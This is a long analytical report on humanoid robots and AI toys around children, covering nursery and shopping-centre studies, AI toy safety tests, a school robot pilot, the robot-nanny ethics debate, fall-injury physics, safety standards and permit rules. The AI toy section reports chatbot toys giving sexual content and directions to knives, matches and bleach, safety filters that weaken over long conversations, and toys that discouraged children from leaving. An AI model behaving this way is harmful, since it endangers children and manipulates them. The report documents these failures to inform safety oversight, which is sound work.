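The test would need many hours. Even if a carer watched for 300 hours and never had to intervene, the true rate of necessary interventions could still be as high as one every 100 hours, at 95% confidence. For a nanny working 40 hours a week, that is one every two and a half weeks.

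## Robots and talking toys in homes, schools and public places

A child who is delighted by a robot may forget it within a month. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers described a "ten-hour barrier" because people typically lost interest in a commercial robot after spending less than ten hours in total with it. In *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*, Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007) tested whether a more advanced robot could hold interest for longer. From March to July 2005, they put QRIO, a humanoid prototype from Sony, in a classroom of toddlers aged 18 to 24 months at the University of California, San Diego.

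### Five months in a nursery

QRIO was 23 inches tall, about the height of the Nao robots common in laboratory experiments. It spent 45 sessions with the toddlers, averaging 50 minutes each, and the children could leave for two other play areas whenever they liked. Five students who did not know the purpose of the study watched videos of 15 of the sessions and turned a dial to rate how well the children and the robot were getting on.

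The ratings rose over the first 27 sessions, but slowly to begin with. QRIO had plenty of moves but responded so slowly that a child had often gone by the time it waved. From the 11th session it giggled as soon as anyone touched its head, and this simple reaction started many of the later interactions.

Then the researchers made QRIO predictable for 15 sessions, and the ratings fell sharply. In six of those sessions it danced to the same song 20 times in a row, and the toddlers' engagement fell to about 37% of its initial level in roughly four minutes. A dance that had cost a great deal to choreograph held their attention no better than a simple program that moved the robot in response to what its cameras picked up. The ratings recovered when the researchers restored QRIO's full range of behaviour for the last three sessions.

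Faraday Future's humanoid robot could please people with the same dance all afternoon in Brooklyn Bridge Park because its audience kept changing. If the robot were in a home, the dance would no longer be new to a child by the end of the first afternoon.

By the end of the five months, the toddlers touched QRIO in the same places they touched each other, mostly the hands and arms. They were rough with a lookalike toy robot that did not move by itself, but never with QRIO. When its battery ran low and it lay down, they often put a blanket over it and said "night-night". Early on, some of them cried when it fell over. A month later they were helping it up, sometimes after a teacher had asked them not to. Helping up the All-New Futurist would be riskier, because it weighs more than four times as much as a typical toddler.

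A person also partly controlled QRIO, but much less than Rao controlled the robot in Brooklyn. The operator sent a command about once every 141 seconds, or roughly 21 times in a 50-minute session, to suggest a direction or an action such as dancing or sitting down. Tanaka and colleagues found that these commands did little more than add variety when the robot was idle, turn it towards the middle of the room and keep it from walking into furniture. They concluded that QRIO was almost ready to work alone.

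That conclusion is fair for a playmate, but the study provides very little evidence about childcare. Teachers looked after the children throughout, so QRIO never had to stop one child from hitting another with a toy. The study also covered only one classroom and had no comparison class without a robot. It is still good evidence that toddlers can stay fond of a humanoid for months.

### Children in an Osaka shopping centre

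IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes how researchers sent a remotely operated Robovie 2 around a shopping complex in Osaka, Japan. If someone stood in its way, the robot politely asked them to move, and it turned back if they did not. Groups of unsupervised children blocked it on purpose. Some then kicked and punched it, one called it an idiot eight times, and on a couple of occasions a child hit it on the head with a bottle.

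*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) presents a statistical model, based on these observations, of when abuse occurs. The main risk factors were children being in groups and having no adults nearby. The robot estimated its risk from how long an interaction had lasted, how crowded the corridor was and whether the people around it were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. If the risk was high, it moved towards a crowd or a tall person. This reduced the abuse, but the robot had to abandon its task. A robot nanny could hardly use the same method, because it would be working when no adults were around and would have to leave the child behind.

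Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 of the children who had been seriously abusive. IEEE Spectrum reports that 74% of them described the robot as humanlike and only 13% as machinelike, and that half thought their abuse caused it stress or pain. Most had acted out of curiosity or because they enjoyed it. So thinking of a robot as humanlike does not reliably make a child kind to it. With so small a sample, the true share of abusive children who see the robot as humanlike could be anywhere from about half to 90%. The researchers also interviewed only abusive children, so they could not tell whether gentler ones saw the robot differently.

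Later attempts to solve the problem have had mixed results. Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, note that appeals to pity and polite requests do not seem to work well. They had a robot express three kinds of anger: fury, quiet anger, and scolding like an annoyed kindergarten teacher's. In a laboratory experiment, only fury made children block the robot less often.

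The robot's anger level ranged from 0 to 100. It rose by 2 points for every second a child stood in the way and fell by half a point for every second the robot was left alone. Mild anger began at 65, after a child had blocked the robot for about 33 seconds, and strong anger at 95, after about 48 seconds. The robot then needed a minute undisturbed to calm down. When strongly angry, it talked louder, faster and higher, swung its arm and said things like "Get out of the way, now!" Nishiwaki and colleagues accept that some people would object to robots showing anger at all. Shelly, a tortoise-like robot, responds more gently, in a way that a humanoid without a shell couldn't copy directly. When children hit it, it hides its head and limbs in its shell for a while, which reduced the abuse and kept the children interested.

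The toddlers in San Diego knew QRIO well and had teachers with them, while the children in Osaka came across an unfamiliar robot in a corridor, often with friends watching. The Osaka children were probably also older. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but the Osaka model strongly suggests it was adult supervision. The Brooklyn crowd was full of adults, so its good behaviour is a poor guide to how young children would treat a Futurist at home without adults present.

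### What AI toys told the testers

QRIO could giggle and Robovie 2 could ask people to move, but a toy with a language model can talk about almost anything. That makes it a closer comparison for the Futurist, which connects to ChatGPT.

*Trouble in Toyland* (2025), an annual report from the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, covered tests of four such toys. Some discussed sex in depth or offered advice on where a child could find matches and knives. Two of the four sometimes discouraged testers who said they had to leave, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). The most notorious was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Walker's *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*, in The New York Times, reported that problems appeared almost as soon as testing began.

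FoloToy took its AI toys off the market and promised an internal safety audit, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. OpenAI, whose models the company's teddy bear used, told NPR that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies (Michigan Public, 2025).

Two months later, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable" after tests of three other toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children, including some about drugs, sex or risky activities. Testers look for weaknesses, so the proportion may be lower in ordinary use.

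PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, and the results described in Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) show that makers can fix these faults but sometimes don't. Kumma, which is back on sale, now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although its maker had spoken of a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first. It also suggested where to look for plastic bags, bleach and batteries. A $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs gave a ten-point list of places to find knives and explained how to light a match.

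The panda's and the bunny's safety filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. This is the most important finding for a robot nanny, because a babysitter talks to a child on and off all day, and a company's ten-minute test could miss the problem. A toy bear would also have to rely on the child to find the knife drawer, but a humanoid with working hands could open it.

R.J. Cross, PIRG's lead researcher, blames the companies that supply the AI models. They design the models for adults, and some say their chatbots are not for children, yet they let toymakers use them and leave the safeguards to the toymakers. In November, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show the toys are safe. Their letter described a plush bunny, marketed for ages three and up, that could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms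 require users to be at least 13. Amazon replied that it requires sellers to follow the law and supports industry efforts on safeguards. eBay said it continually reviews its policies. By 3 December, consumer advocates were asking US states to ban the toys, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand for* (2026).

Faraday Future may connect to OpenAI's models under terms for developers rather than those for ordinary ChatGPT users, so the age limit may not apply to the Futurist in the same way. But OpenAI would still supply the model and leave the robot company to make it suitable for a seven-year-old, which is the division of labour Cross criticises. FFR could answer much of the concern by trying PIRG's conversations on the Futurist, extending them over a full day and publishing the transcripts.

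Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) argues that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", and that AI toys often break this rule. On this view, even a perfectly polite toy does harm if it supplies the ideas that a child would otherwise have made up, so better filters would not resolve the objection. The objection is weaker against homework help, where a child usually wants an explanation, than against a robot companion present throughout playtime.

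### When the company behind the robot closes

OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy also showed that a toy's conversation can depend on a company the family has never dealt with. Moxie, a small $799 tabletop robot, depended on its own maker. It talked with children of about five to ten to help them practise social skills. In December 2024 the maker, the California company Embodied, announced that a funding round had collapsed and that it was shutting down. The conversations ran on remote servers, so the robots would stop talking when the servers were turned off, and most owners could not expect a refund.

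Some parents then had to tell their child that a robot friend would soon stop talking, and several posted videos of their children crying. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain it. The company later released OpenMoxie, software that let owners keep the robot running from a home computer if they were comfortable installing it.

The Futurist carries a similar risk at more than a hundred times the price, since its maker has warned that it may not stay in business. If the company closed, legs and a balance controller that run on the robot itself would still work, so the family might be left with a humanoid that could dance but no longer talk. FFR could reduce the harm by committing in advance to release the software owners would need to keep the robot talking.

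### Sally and the Salamanca school district

Schools have been considering humanoids too. In June 2026 the school board in Salamanca, a small city on Seneca Nation land in western New York, agreed to buy one called Sally from Realbotix, a company unconnected with Faraday Future. *Rural NY School District Will Be One of First to Bring Humanoid* (Manno, 2026) describes a seated robot with silicone skin and long brown hair. It could move its upper body and face. The $57,590 price included an on-screen version that pupils could consult on their laptops. The district planned to use the robot first in high school courses in AI and robotics.

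Superintendent Mark Beehler argued that his pupils otherwise have to travel one to two hours to see new technology, and that they would learn from maintaining and updating the robot as well as from talking to it, according to an Associated Press report in Education Week (2026). George Borrello, the local state senator, told Manno that Sally could tutor children whose families cannot afford a private tutor. His argument is serious because about 79% of the district's pupils are economically disadvantaged, although the laptop version could do most of the tutoring without the physical robot.

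Parents and teachers who opposed Sally worried about pupils' personal information. Sierra Abrams, a parent, thought AI would add to the community's environmental problems. Melinda Person, president of the state teachers' union, said pupils need "real relationships with caring adults" and attacked Realbotix's link to a sister company that makes sex dolls. Realbotix replied that the two businesses share no staff, premises or products. The link is embarrassing, but it doesn't affect how well Sally would teach.

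Betty Rosa, the state education commissioner, found that the district had described Sally inconsistently. It had assured her that the robot would not deliver lessons, but a presentation to its own board called it a "tutoring platform". Accounts of what Sally would remember also seemed to conflict. Andrew Kiguel, Realbotix's chief executive, told Manno that pupils would give an identification number and the robot would continue the previous day's conversation, but the district said on social media that it would not collect pupils' personal information.

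Manno (2026) reported in *Western New York School District Hits Pause on Robot Teacher Amid Scrutiny* that the district put the project on hold on 24 July, hours after Rosa wrote that she remained concerned about a humanoid's effect in a classroom. The district said it was pausing to work on privacy agreements and consult the community, so the plan may return. Person then asked the state for "heightened protections" against humanoid robots in class, according to Gould (2026) in *Aborted plan for life-like robot in NY classroom alarms state teachers union*. A week after the pause, a member of the State Assembly introduced *An act to amend the education law, in relation to human-led instruction* (New York State Assembly, 2026), which also covers AI in schools.

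Sally's design was more cautious than that of the worst toys. Realbotix gave it the district's curriculum, cut it off from the public internet and trained it to say "I don't know" rather than invent an answer. It would alert school administrators to mentions of suicide or self-harm. When Kiguel told the on-screen version that he was being bullied and wanted revenge, it sympathised and advised telling a trusted adult. But he chose the question and ran the demonstration himself, and the filters in the panda and the bunny weakened over longer conversations.

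Realbotix concedes that it has not provided evidence that a physical robot improves learning more than AI software alone, according to Hot 97's *New York School To Introduce AI-Powered Humanoid Robot Teacher*. The district planned to judge the pilot mainly by asking pupils and teachers what they thought of it, which would have shown whether they liked Sally. It could have tested whether the body was worth paying for by giving half the pupils only the laptop version and comparing the two groups' marks.

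Beehler, the superintendent who had agreed to buy a robot for his classrooms, also insisted that a robot could never replace a human in a school, and called teaching "a human-to-human process". Faraday Future's staff were more ambitious and hoped for a robot teacher.

### The argument over robot nannies

The ethical argument about robot childcare predates the Futurist. In 2010 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, and Amanda Sharkey, a psychologist and computer scientist, published *The crying shame of robot nannies* in the journal Interaction Studies. Their main concern was attachment, the bond an infant forms with its carers. Psychologists think a secure bond depends on a carer who notices the child's signals and responds sensitively and consistently. Children who get very little such care, for instance in badly run orphanages, can have lasting emotional and social difficulties.

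The Sharkeys argue that robots can be engaging enough for children to bond with and safe enough for parents to leave children alone with them, so parents may use them for longer and longer. But they say a robot cannot read a baby's needs as a sensitive person does, so a child who spends most of the day with one might not get the care needed to form a secure attachment. Their warning is about long or near-exclusive care rather than a few supervised hours of play.

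Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, replied in the same issue with *Why robot nannies probably won't do much psychological damage*. The case for that conclusion depends heavily on what the robot would replace. Children have grown up well with parents, siblings, nurseries or paid carers, and few have an adult's full attention all day. A robot that replaces an hour of television while a parent cooks is unlikely to harm attachment and might be an improvement, but the Sharkeys' worry is much stronger if the robot replaces the parent.

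The two sides therefore differ mainly over how parents would use the robots and how much human care a child can lose before it matters. The QRIO study supports one step in the Sharkeys' argument, because the toddlers did bond with a robot. Tanaka and colleagues compared the importance of touch in their classroom to Harry Harlow's experiments on infant monkeys raised by artificial mothers. Those monkeys clung to a soft dummy, but many of them grew up socially disturbed, so bonding with a substitute doesn't prove that the substitute is adequate. The toddlers, though, had a robot for under an hour at a time and teachers with them throughout, and nobody reported any harm, as both Bryson and the Sharkeys would expect.

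Moxie's closure shows that a robot can harm children even without long hours of use, because every family can lose it at once when an investor pulls out. Human nannies also leave, but rarely all on the same day. The toy tests concern bad advice rather than attachment, although a toy that discourages a child from leaving can take up time the child could have spent with people.

A direct study would measure the attachment itself. Psychologists usually do this by having a parent leave an infant briefly in an unfamiliar room and watching how the infant behaves when the parent comes back. In typical middle-class North American samples, about 62% of infants are securely attached. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%, researchers would need about 270 infants with a robot carer and 270 without. Faraday Future has sold far fewer full-size robots than that. Families who left an infant with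 a robot for long hours would also differ from other families in money, working hours and stress, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign babies to robots at random. Much of the disagreement will probably remain unresolved until many families own such robots, and by then any harm would already have happened.

### What people tell pollsters

AFP wrote in its December report that "some 55 percent of Americans have misgivings about AI". The version in Japan Today does not give the pollster, date or question, so readers cannot trace the figure to a survey from the article. The figure is at least plausible, because when the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life, 50% said they were more concerned than excited. Another 10% were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally.

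Neither figure is about robots or children. Someone who worries about AI because of jobs or faked videos might still welcome a robot that reads to a toddler, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day might be horrified by the idea. AFP mentions the 55% in connection with bar and restaurant work, not childcare.

In early 2012, interviewers for the European Commission's Eurobarometer asked 26,751 people aged 15 and over across the European Union about robots. When asked in which areas robots should be banned, 60% named the care of children, elderly people and disabled people, and 34% named education. Because the care option combined three groups, the 60% could include people who objected only to robots caring for elderly people. The survey is also 14 years old, and most respondents had probably never had a conversation with a machine.

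The wording would matter just as much in a new survey. "Would you let a robot care for your child?" could mean ten minutes of stories with a parent in the next room, or a whole working day with nobody else in the house. A parent could sensibly answer yes to one and no to the other. A more useful poll would describe the robot, give the child's age, and say how long the two would be alone together and whether a person could take over the controls.

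## Falls, injuries and safety standards

A person who takes control of a humanoid can't always make it safe by switching it off. A four-wheeled delivery robot stops and stays upright when it loses power, but a two-legged humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its motors, so without power its joints fold and it falls.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the term "actively controlled stability" for this kind of balance, which two-wheeled balancing robots also need. A safer way to stop such a robot is to keep its motors powered until it has halted and knelt, then switch it off. But this requires a working battery, computer and motors, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for stopping.

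A humanoid can also hurt someone without falling, for example by pinching a finger in a joint. At the Futurist's peak knee torque of 320 newton-metres, a finger caught five centimetres from the centre of the joint would take a force of 6,400 newtons, about the weight of 650 kilograms. Walking takes much less torque, but a force far below 6,400 newtons can break a finger. An arm or leg can also swing suddenly when a stored routine starts. The battery, probably lithium-ion, holds about as much energy as two large e-bike batteries and could catch fire if damaged or charged incorrectly.

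The radio link to the handset can also fail. A robot that kept following its last command at one metre per second would walk three metres during a three-second dropout, so its software should make it stand still almost as soon as the signal disappears. Someone else might also take control of the robot. The FCC's (2026) fact sheet on its July restrictions quotes a warning from US security agencies that hostile actors could use foreign-made robots' data to "remotely commandeer" them, but it gives no example of this happening.

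### How hard a 55-kilogram robot falls

The energy released in a fall is mass times gravity times the height that the centre of mass drops. Faraday Future has published the All-New Futurist's weight and height but not its centre of mass, so 0.9 metres, just over half its height, is an estimate:

*E* = *mgh* = 55 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 490 joules

The falling robot would release as much energy as a five-kilogram bowling ball dropped from ten metres. But that energy is spread over its whole body, so the speed of the part that hits a child matters more than the total energy.

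The simplest way to estimate that speed is to treat the robot as a stiff, uniform rod of length *L* pivoting at its feet. The energy lost in falling, *mgL*/2, becomes energy of rotation, *mv*²/6, where *v* is the speed of the head. This gives:

*v* = √(3*gL*) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.73) ≈ 7.1 metres per second

That speed is about 16 miles per hour, faster than the 5.8 metres per second (13 miles per hour) a loose object would reach falling from the same height. The top of a toppling rod gains extra speed because the rest of the rod pulls it down.

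Unlike a stiff rod, a real humanoid would probably buckle at the knees. Its feet might also slide and its motors might resist the fall, all of which could make the head land more slowly. Its centre of mass would end up several centimetres above the ground, and walking at one metre per second would add only about 28 joules. A head speed of seven metres per second is therefore reasonable for a bad fall but too high for a typical one.

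If the robot fell onto a standing child, its head would hit the child partway down. For a robot of height *L* and a child of height *h*, the head's speed at impact would be √(3*g*(*L* − *h*)), or about 4.8 metres per second for a three-year-old who is 95 centimetres tall. The head could hit that child 1.4 metres from the robot's feet.

The US standard for protecting car occupants, FMVSS 208, sets head injury limits that can be used for comparison. It uses the head injury criterion (HIC), which combines how sharply a head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts. For a constant acceleration of *A* times gravity over *T* seconds, HIC = *TA*^2.5. The limits are 390 for a dummy representing a one-year-old, 570 for a three-year-old and 700 for a six-year-old.

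In the rod model, the robot's head hits as if it weighed a third of the whole robot, about 18 kilograms. A three-year-old's head weighs about 2.7 kilograms, so the blow would push it to about 4.2 metres per second. How violent that is depends on how far the robot's surface and the child's scalp compress:

| Total compression | Acceleration of the child's head | HIC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 millimetres | 204 times gravity | about 1,240 |
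| 10 millimetres | 102 times gravity | about 440 |
| 20 millimetres | 51 times gravity | about 150 |

The limit of 570 corresponds to about eight millimetres. A blow from a hard plastic head could easily exceed the limit, while a few centimetres of soft foam might keep the blow well below it. But the comparison is rough, and a result under the limit would not mean the fall was harmless. Carmakers' dummy tests do not simulate a robot landing on a child, and HIC does not measure crushing. The child could also then hit the pavement. A baby on the floor would be at greater risk, because the robot would be moving faster on impact.

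### Verified injuries and viral clips

The best-documented injury to a child came from a kick rather than a fall. On 12 November 2025, a Unitree humanoid kicked a girl in the face and knocked out several of her baby teeth while she was visiting a science museum in Xiangyang, China, with her kindergarten, according to *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿* (羊城晚报 [Yangcheng Evening News], 2026). Local officials said that staff had been rehearsing a show that was not yet open to the public and had misjudged the safe distance. The company running the museum's exhibits confirmed the incident and said it had reached a settlement with the family.

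三立新聞網's *5歲女童遭機器人「爆頭迴旋踢」！噴血慘斷4顆牙 官方證實* (2026), from a Taiwanese broadcaster, adds that the girl was five, lost four teeth and had a torn upper lip. It places the kick during a performance rather than a rehearsal, which affects who should have been standing where.

Less is certain about the other widely reported kick. A video from an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-west China, shows a humanoid hitting a kindergarten boy in the stomach during a martial arts display. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026, The Asia Business Daily) reports that the boy leaned in close as the robot made a spinning kick, and reportedly escaped serious injury. Chinese media identified the robot as a Unitree G1, the model that played with children in Brooklyn Bridge Park in March.

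NBC News posted the clip on Facebook on 8 June, and a local news site in Idaho was still covering it a week later (Johnson, 2026, *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park*). These outlets all showed the same few seconds of video, so the repeated coverage adds no evidence. The video is good evidence that the robot hit the boy, but it can't show whether he had an internal injury.

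Lim gives the G1's kicking force as about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10-kilogram object. But 100 newtons is roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object at rest, and a moving one could hit much harder. Without details of how the force was measured, the figure is little help in judging the danger.

*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot in Xinjiang was working "as intended". This is plausible, and it should worry anyone planning a similar show, because a robot can perform a stored kick correctly with a child in the way. A whole-body controller such as SONIC would not stop the kick, because it uses no camera images. The Futurist's dances in Brooklyn probably came from stored routines too, so its safety would have depended on Rao, the other staff and the choice of moves.

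Lim also mentions a dancing G1 whose arm injured a child at a festival in Shanxi province in March, and a robot that left its track and ran into a spectator at a "Robot Olympics" in China. Both accounts are plausible, but Lim gives no names or medical details, so they are weaker evidence than the Xiangyang case.

### Why incidents don't give an injury rate

Nobody has published how many hours humanoid robots have spent near people, so news reports of injuries can't be used to calculate an hourly injury rate. Three hypothetical injuries to children would amount to one every 3,333 hours if humanoids had performed among the public for 10,000 hours, or one every 333,333 hours if they had performed for a million.

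The number of injuries is uncertain too. The Xiangyang kick became national news more than nine months after it happened, and families who settle privately may never speak to a reporter. Videos, however, make injuries seem more common than they are, because footage of a robot kicking a child spreads far more widely than footage of a robot operating without incident.

Reports of Faraday Future's walks in Brooklyn and on Fifth Avenue describe no injuries, but these outings can't establish how often its robots would injure people. Even six hours among crowds without an injury would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every two hours. The company could estimate the rate much better by logging its robots' hours near people and publishing the total alongside every fall, collision and emergency stop.

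### A safety engineer's lawsuit against Figure

Companies' private tests may contain some of the most useful evidence about humanoids' strength. On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the US robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), Gruendel claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also alleges that it dismissed several of his proposals to reduce risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

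Gruendel, a former Figure engineer, says he warned that the company's robots were strong enough to "fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed him for poor performance (Notebookcheck, *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*).

A complaint presents one side's case, and a former employee seeking damages has reason to state it forcefully. Figure, which investors had valued at $39 billion two months earlier, has an even larger financial reason to deny it. The claim about skulls is easier to check than the reason for the firing, because engineers can measure the force of a robot's arm. That measurement would apply only to Figure's robot, and the Futurist's arms could be stronger or weaker.

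### What the ISO standards cover

ISO's standards give manufacturers a common list of hazards to address, but following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The closest match for a robot nanny is ISO 13482, which covers three types of personal care robots: mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people (ISO, 2014). A humanoid that fetched things for a family would probably count as a mobile servant.

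The standard requires manufacturers to design out dangers where they can, add protective measures against those that remain, and tell users about any remaining risks. According to a consumer guide from BSI, the British national standards body, the standard also requires a risk assessment but does not cover robotic toys or ethical issues. A humanoid that mainly sings and dances for children could be hard to classify, because a parent might call it a toy even if its maker calls it a servant.

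In June 2026, ISO listed a new edition as a final draft awaiting approval. It extends the standard to service robots in homes and businesses. The contents page of the draft that ISO (2024) circulated for voting has separate headings for power failure or shutdown, instability during travel, instability after a collision, and physical contact between robots and people. These are the right subjects for a walking humanoid, but the protection they give depends on the limits and tests under each heading.

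ISO is also writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance actively. BSI explained in its case for a new standard that earlier industrial standards left these machines out. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a parts supplier that is helping to write the standard. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment on the text.

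Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 will not apply to a demonstration like the one in Brooklyn. It covers industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it does not cover robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. The event was held in a public park and Rao used a handset, either of which would put it outside the standard's scope. For robots used in other places, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482.

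Another standard, IEC 63682, covers the safety of household robots. BSI released a draft, *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026), for comment in January. A family that buys a humanoid in late 2026 will therefore do so while the most relevant rules are still changing.

### What FCC certification tests

In April 2026 Faraday Future announced that its four-legged Aegis robot had passed "all of the required compliance certification" for sale in the United States. It said its Futurist and Master humanoids had already passed theirs. The company attributed the tests to the FCC and said they ensured that Aegis met all applicable "safety, security, and spectrum standards". A parent could easily take this to mean that a government laboratory had checked whether the robot might hurt someone.

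According to the FCC's *Approval Guide*, authorisation limits harmful radio interference and covers matters such as people's exposure to radio energy and whether wireless handsets work with hearing aids. The exposure limits are a safety requirement, and may be what the company meant by "safety". But the guide describes no test of how a robot falls, how hard its arms hit or whether its joints trap fingers.

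The FCC usually leaves testing to accredited laboratories. According to the agency, a separate certification body then reviews the results and issues the certificate. Details of every certified device go into a public database, so Faraday Future could make its claim easy to check by giving each robot's certification number.

The April announcement came two months before the All-New Futurist, so it referred to the earlier model. In the summer, Faraday Future said that all the robots it was selling had FCC certification. At the same time, it listed as a risk that its planned robots might not comply with all applicable US rules.

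None of these announcements describes a fall, impact or pinch test, with or without a child-sized dummy. The company or its supplier may have done such tests privately, but a buyer can't rely on unpublished results. Toppling a Futurist several times onto a crash-test dummy the size of a three-year-old would replace the guess about padding with a measurement, and would cost little compared with developing a humanoid.

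The US Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve most products before they go on sale, but companies must report defects that could create a substantial risk of injury. Products designed mainly for children aged 12 or under need independent testing against the rules that apply to them. A general-purpose humanoid sold for reception work and research would probably not count as a children's product, even if a family used it as a nanny.

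### Safeguards for a public demonstration

Distance protects people against kicks and falls. A falling Futurist could reach 1.73 metres from its feet, or farther with an arm stretched out, and the robot could travel another 40 centimetres before an operator's command to stop took effect. Allowing for a stumbling step, a clear space of about three metres all round would be sensible. A running child can cross that in little more than a second, so the space needs a barrier or enough staff to keep children out. Faraday Future's robot danced with visitors and posed beside them in Brooklyn, so distance can't have been the visitors' main protection throughout.

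A spotter walks within arm's reach of the robot, ready to steady it or pull a child away. A fall is much easier to stop early. Holding the robot at a 10-degree lean takes a push of about 60 newtons at shoulder height, roughly the effort of lifting a six-kilogram bag. At 45 degrees it takes about 350 newtons, and by then the robot is also moving fast. In the rod model, a robot already leaning five degrees would reach the three-year-old's head in about 1.1 seconds. Rao could not have watched the route, worked the handset and caught the robot in that time, so the spotter should be somebody else. Reports mention other staff in the park but do not describe anyone in that role.

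Speed limits reduce collisions. Halving the walking speed from one metre per second to half a metre cuts the energy of a bump by three quarters and gives people more time to move. It has almost no effect on the energy of a fall, nearly all of which comes from the robot's height. The arms and legs need their own limits. Deleting high kicks from the stored routines would have prevented the injury in Xiangyang, even though the girl was standing in the wrong place.

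A tether, which is a strap from the robot's shoulders to a rolling overhead frame, can catch a falling robot before it gains much speed and still let it walk. The frame has to be heavy or wide enough not to tip over. The strap has to stay slack in normal use, because a balance controller trained with the robot's feet on the ground may react violently if they lift off. A tether doesn't prevent kicks or pinched fingers, and children could trip over the frame.

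These measures suit a demonstration better than childcare. A robot nanny can't keep three metres from a child it is feeding, and a family that had to provide a spotter would already have an adult in the room. For a demonstration such as a song in the park, Faraday Future could seat the robot on a sturdy bench before letting children come close. The robot would then have a much shorter distance to fall, and a spotter could concentrate on its arms and the children's fingers.

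## Permits, consent and the recording of children

The Brooklyn Bridge Park Corporation, the not-for-profit arm of New York City that runs the park, can refuse an event permit if it doubts that visitors would be safe, according to Brooklyn Bridge Park's *Permit Terms and Conditions*. It is unclear whether Faraday Future needed a permit for 25 October or asked for one. The summary in IBTimes UK mentions remote control and data collection but no permit, which isn't evidence either way, since reporters seldom ask about paperwork.

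### What the park regulates

Brooklyn Bridge Park's *Get a Permit*, *Special Event Permits* and *Film and Photography Permits* contain rules that could apply to walking a robot through the park.

| Subject | Rule | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | An activity with more than 20 people at one time needs a permit | Whether passers-by who stop to watch count |
| Commercial activity | Prohibited unless a permit authorises it, which is rare | Whether showing a product without selling it counts |
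| Marketing events | The organiser must send a proposal and get approval | Whether the company planned the walk as an event |
| Commercial filming | Needs a permit, available on weekdays only | Whether a robot's cameras count as a film shoot |
| Amplified sound | Not permitted | Whether a robot's built-in loudspeaker counts |
| Vehicles | Need the park's approval | Whether a walking robot is a vehicle |

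Casual use of the park needs no permit, and a few employees out with a robot might count as casual use even if a crowd gathered. The rule on marketing events could fit better, because The Christian Post describes the company as promoting a model that weekend. Only the park can say which rule applies.

The robot records as it walks, and its outing was on a Sunday, when Brooklyn Bridge Park issues no film permits. The park never issues them for roaming shoots, and it doesn't accept permits from the mayor's film office. If Faraday Future had permission to record, it probably came through an event permit or a special arrangement. The company may also have needed no permission, since the rules seem to have been written for camera crews. Press activities need no permit, so a newspaper could film the robot freely.

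The park bans drones, but its wording about "launching, landing, or operating" them suggests aircraft. Its permit terms give buses, cars, trucks and vans as examples of vehicles. A humanoid robot doesn't fit either description well. The park's full Rules and Regulations define which activities need a permit, so they are the place to check whether this test did.

The park's permit terms require an application at least 21 days before an event, which in this case meant by 4 October, and the park advises allowing 21 business days. The park can also require liability insurance of at least $1 million per incident. The permit holder must keep the permit at the event, telephone the park immediately about any injury and report accidents in writing within 72 hours. If the company had a permit, the park's files might therefore contain more about any accident than the newspapers reported.

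The name on the permit would matter too, because a company normally can't transfer one. Faraday Future sold its robot business to FFR two days before the walk, and The Christian Post names FFR's business as the promoter. An application from early October could have carried either company's name. Anyone can request permit records under New York's Freedom of Information Law. If the park found no permit, that would show it had issued none, but not that the company had needed one.

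### Children's data under federal law

The main US law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998. It covers websites and online services, including internet-connected toys, that are directed to children under 13 or whose operators actually know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. These operators must notify the parents and get consent in a way that reasonably confirms a parent gave it. Video, photographs and audio count as personal information if they contain a child's image or voice.

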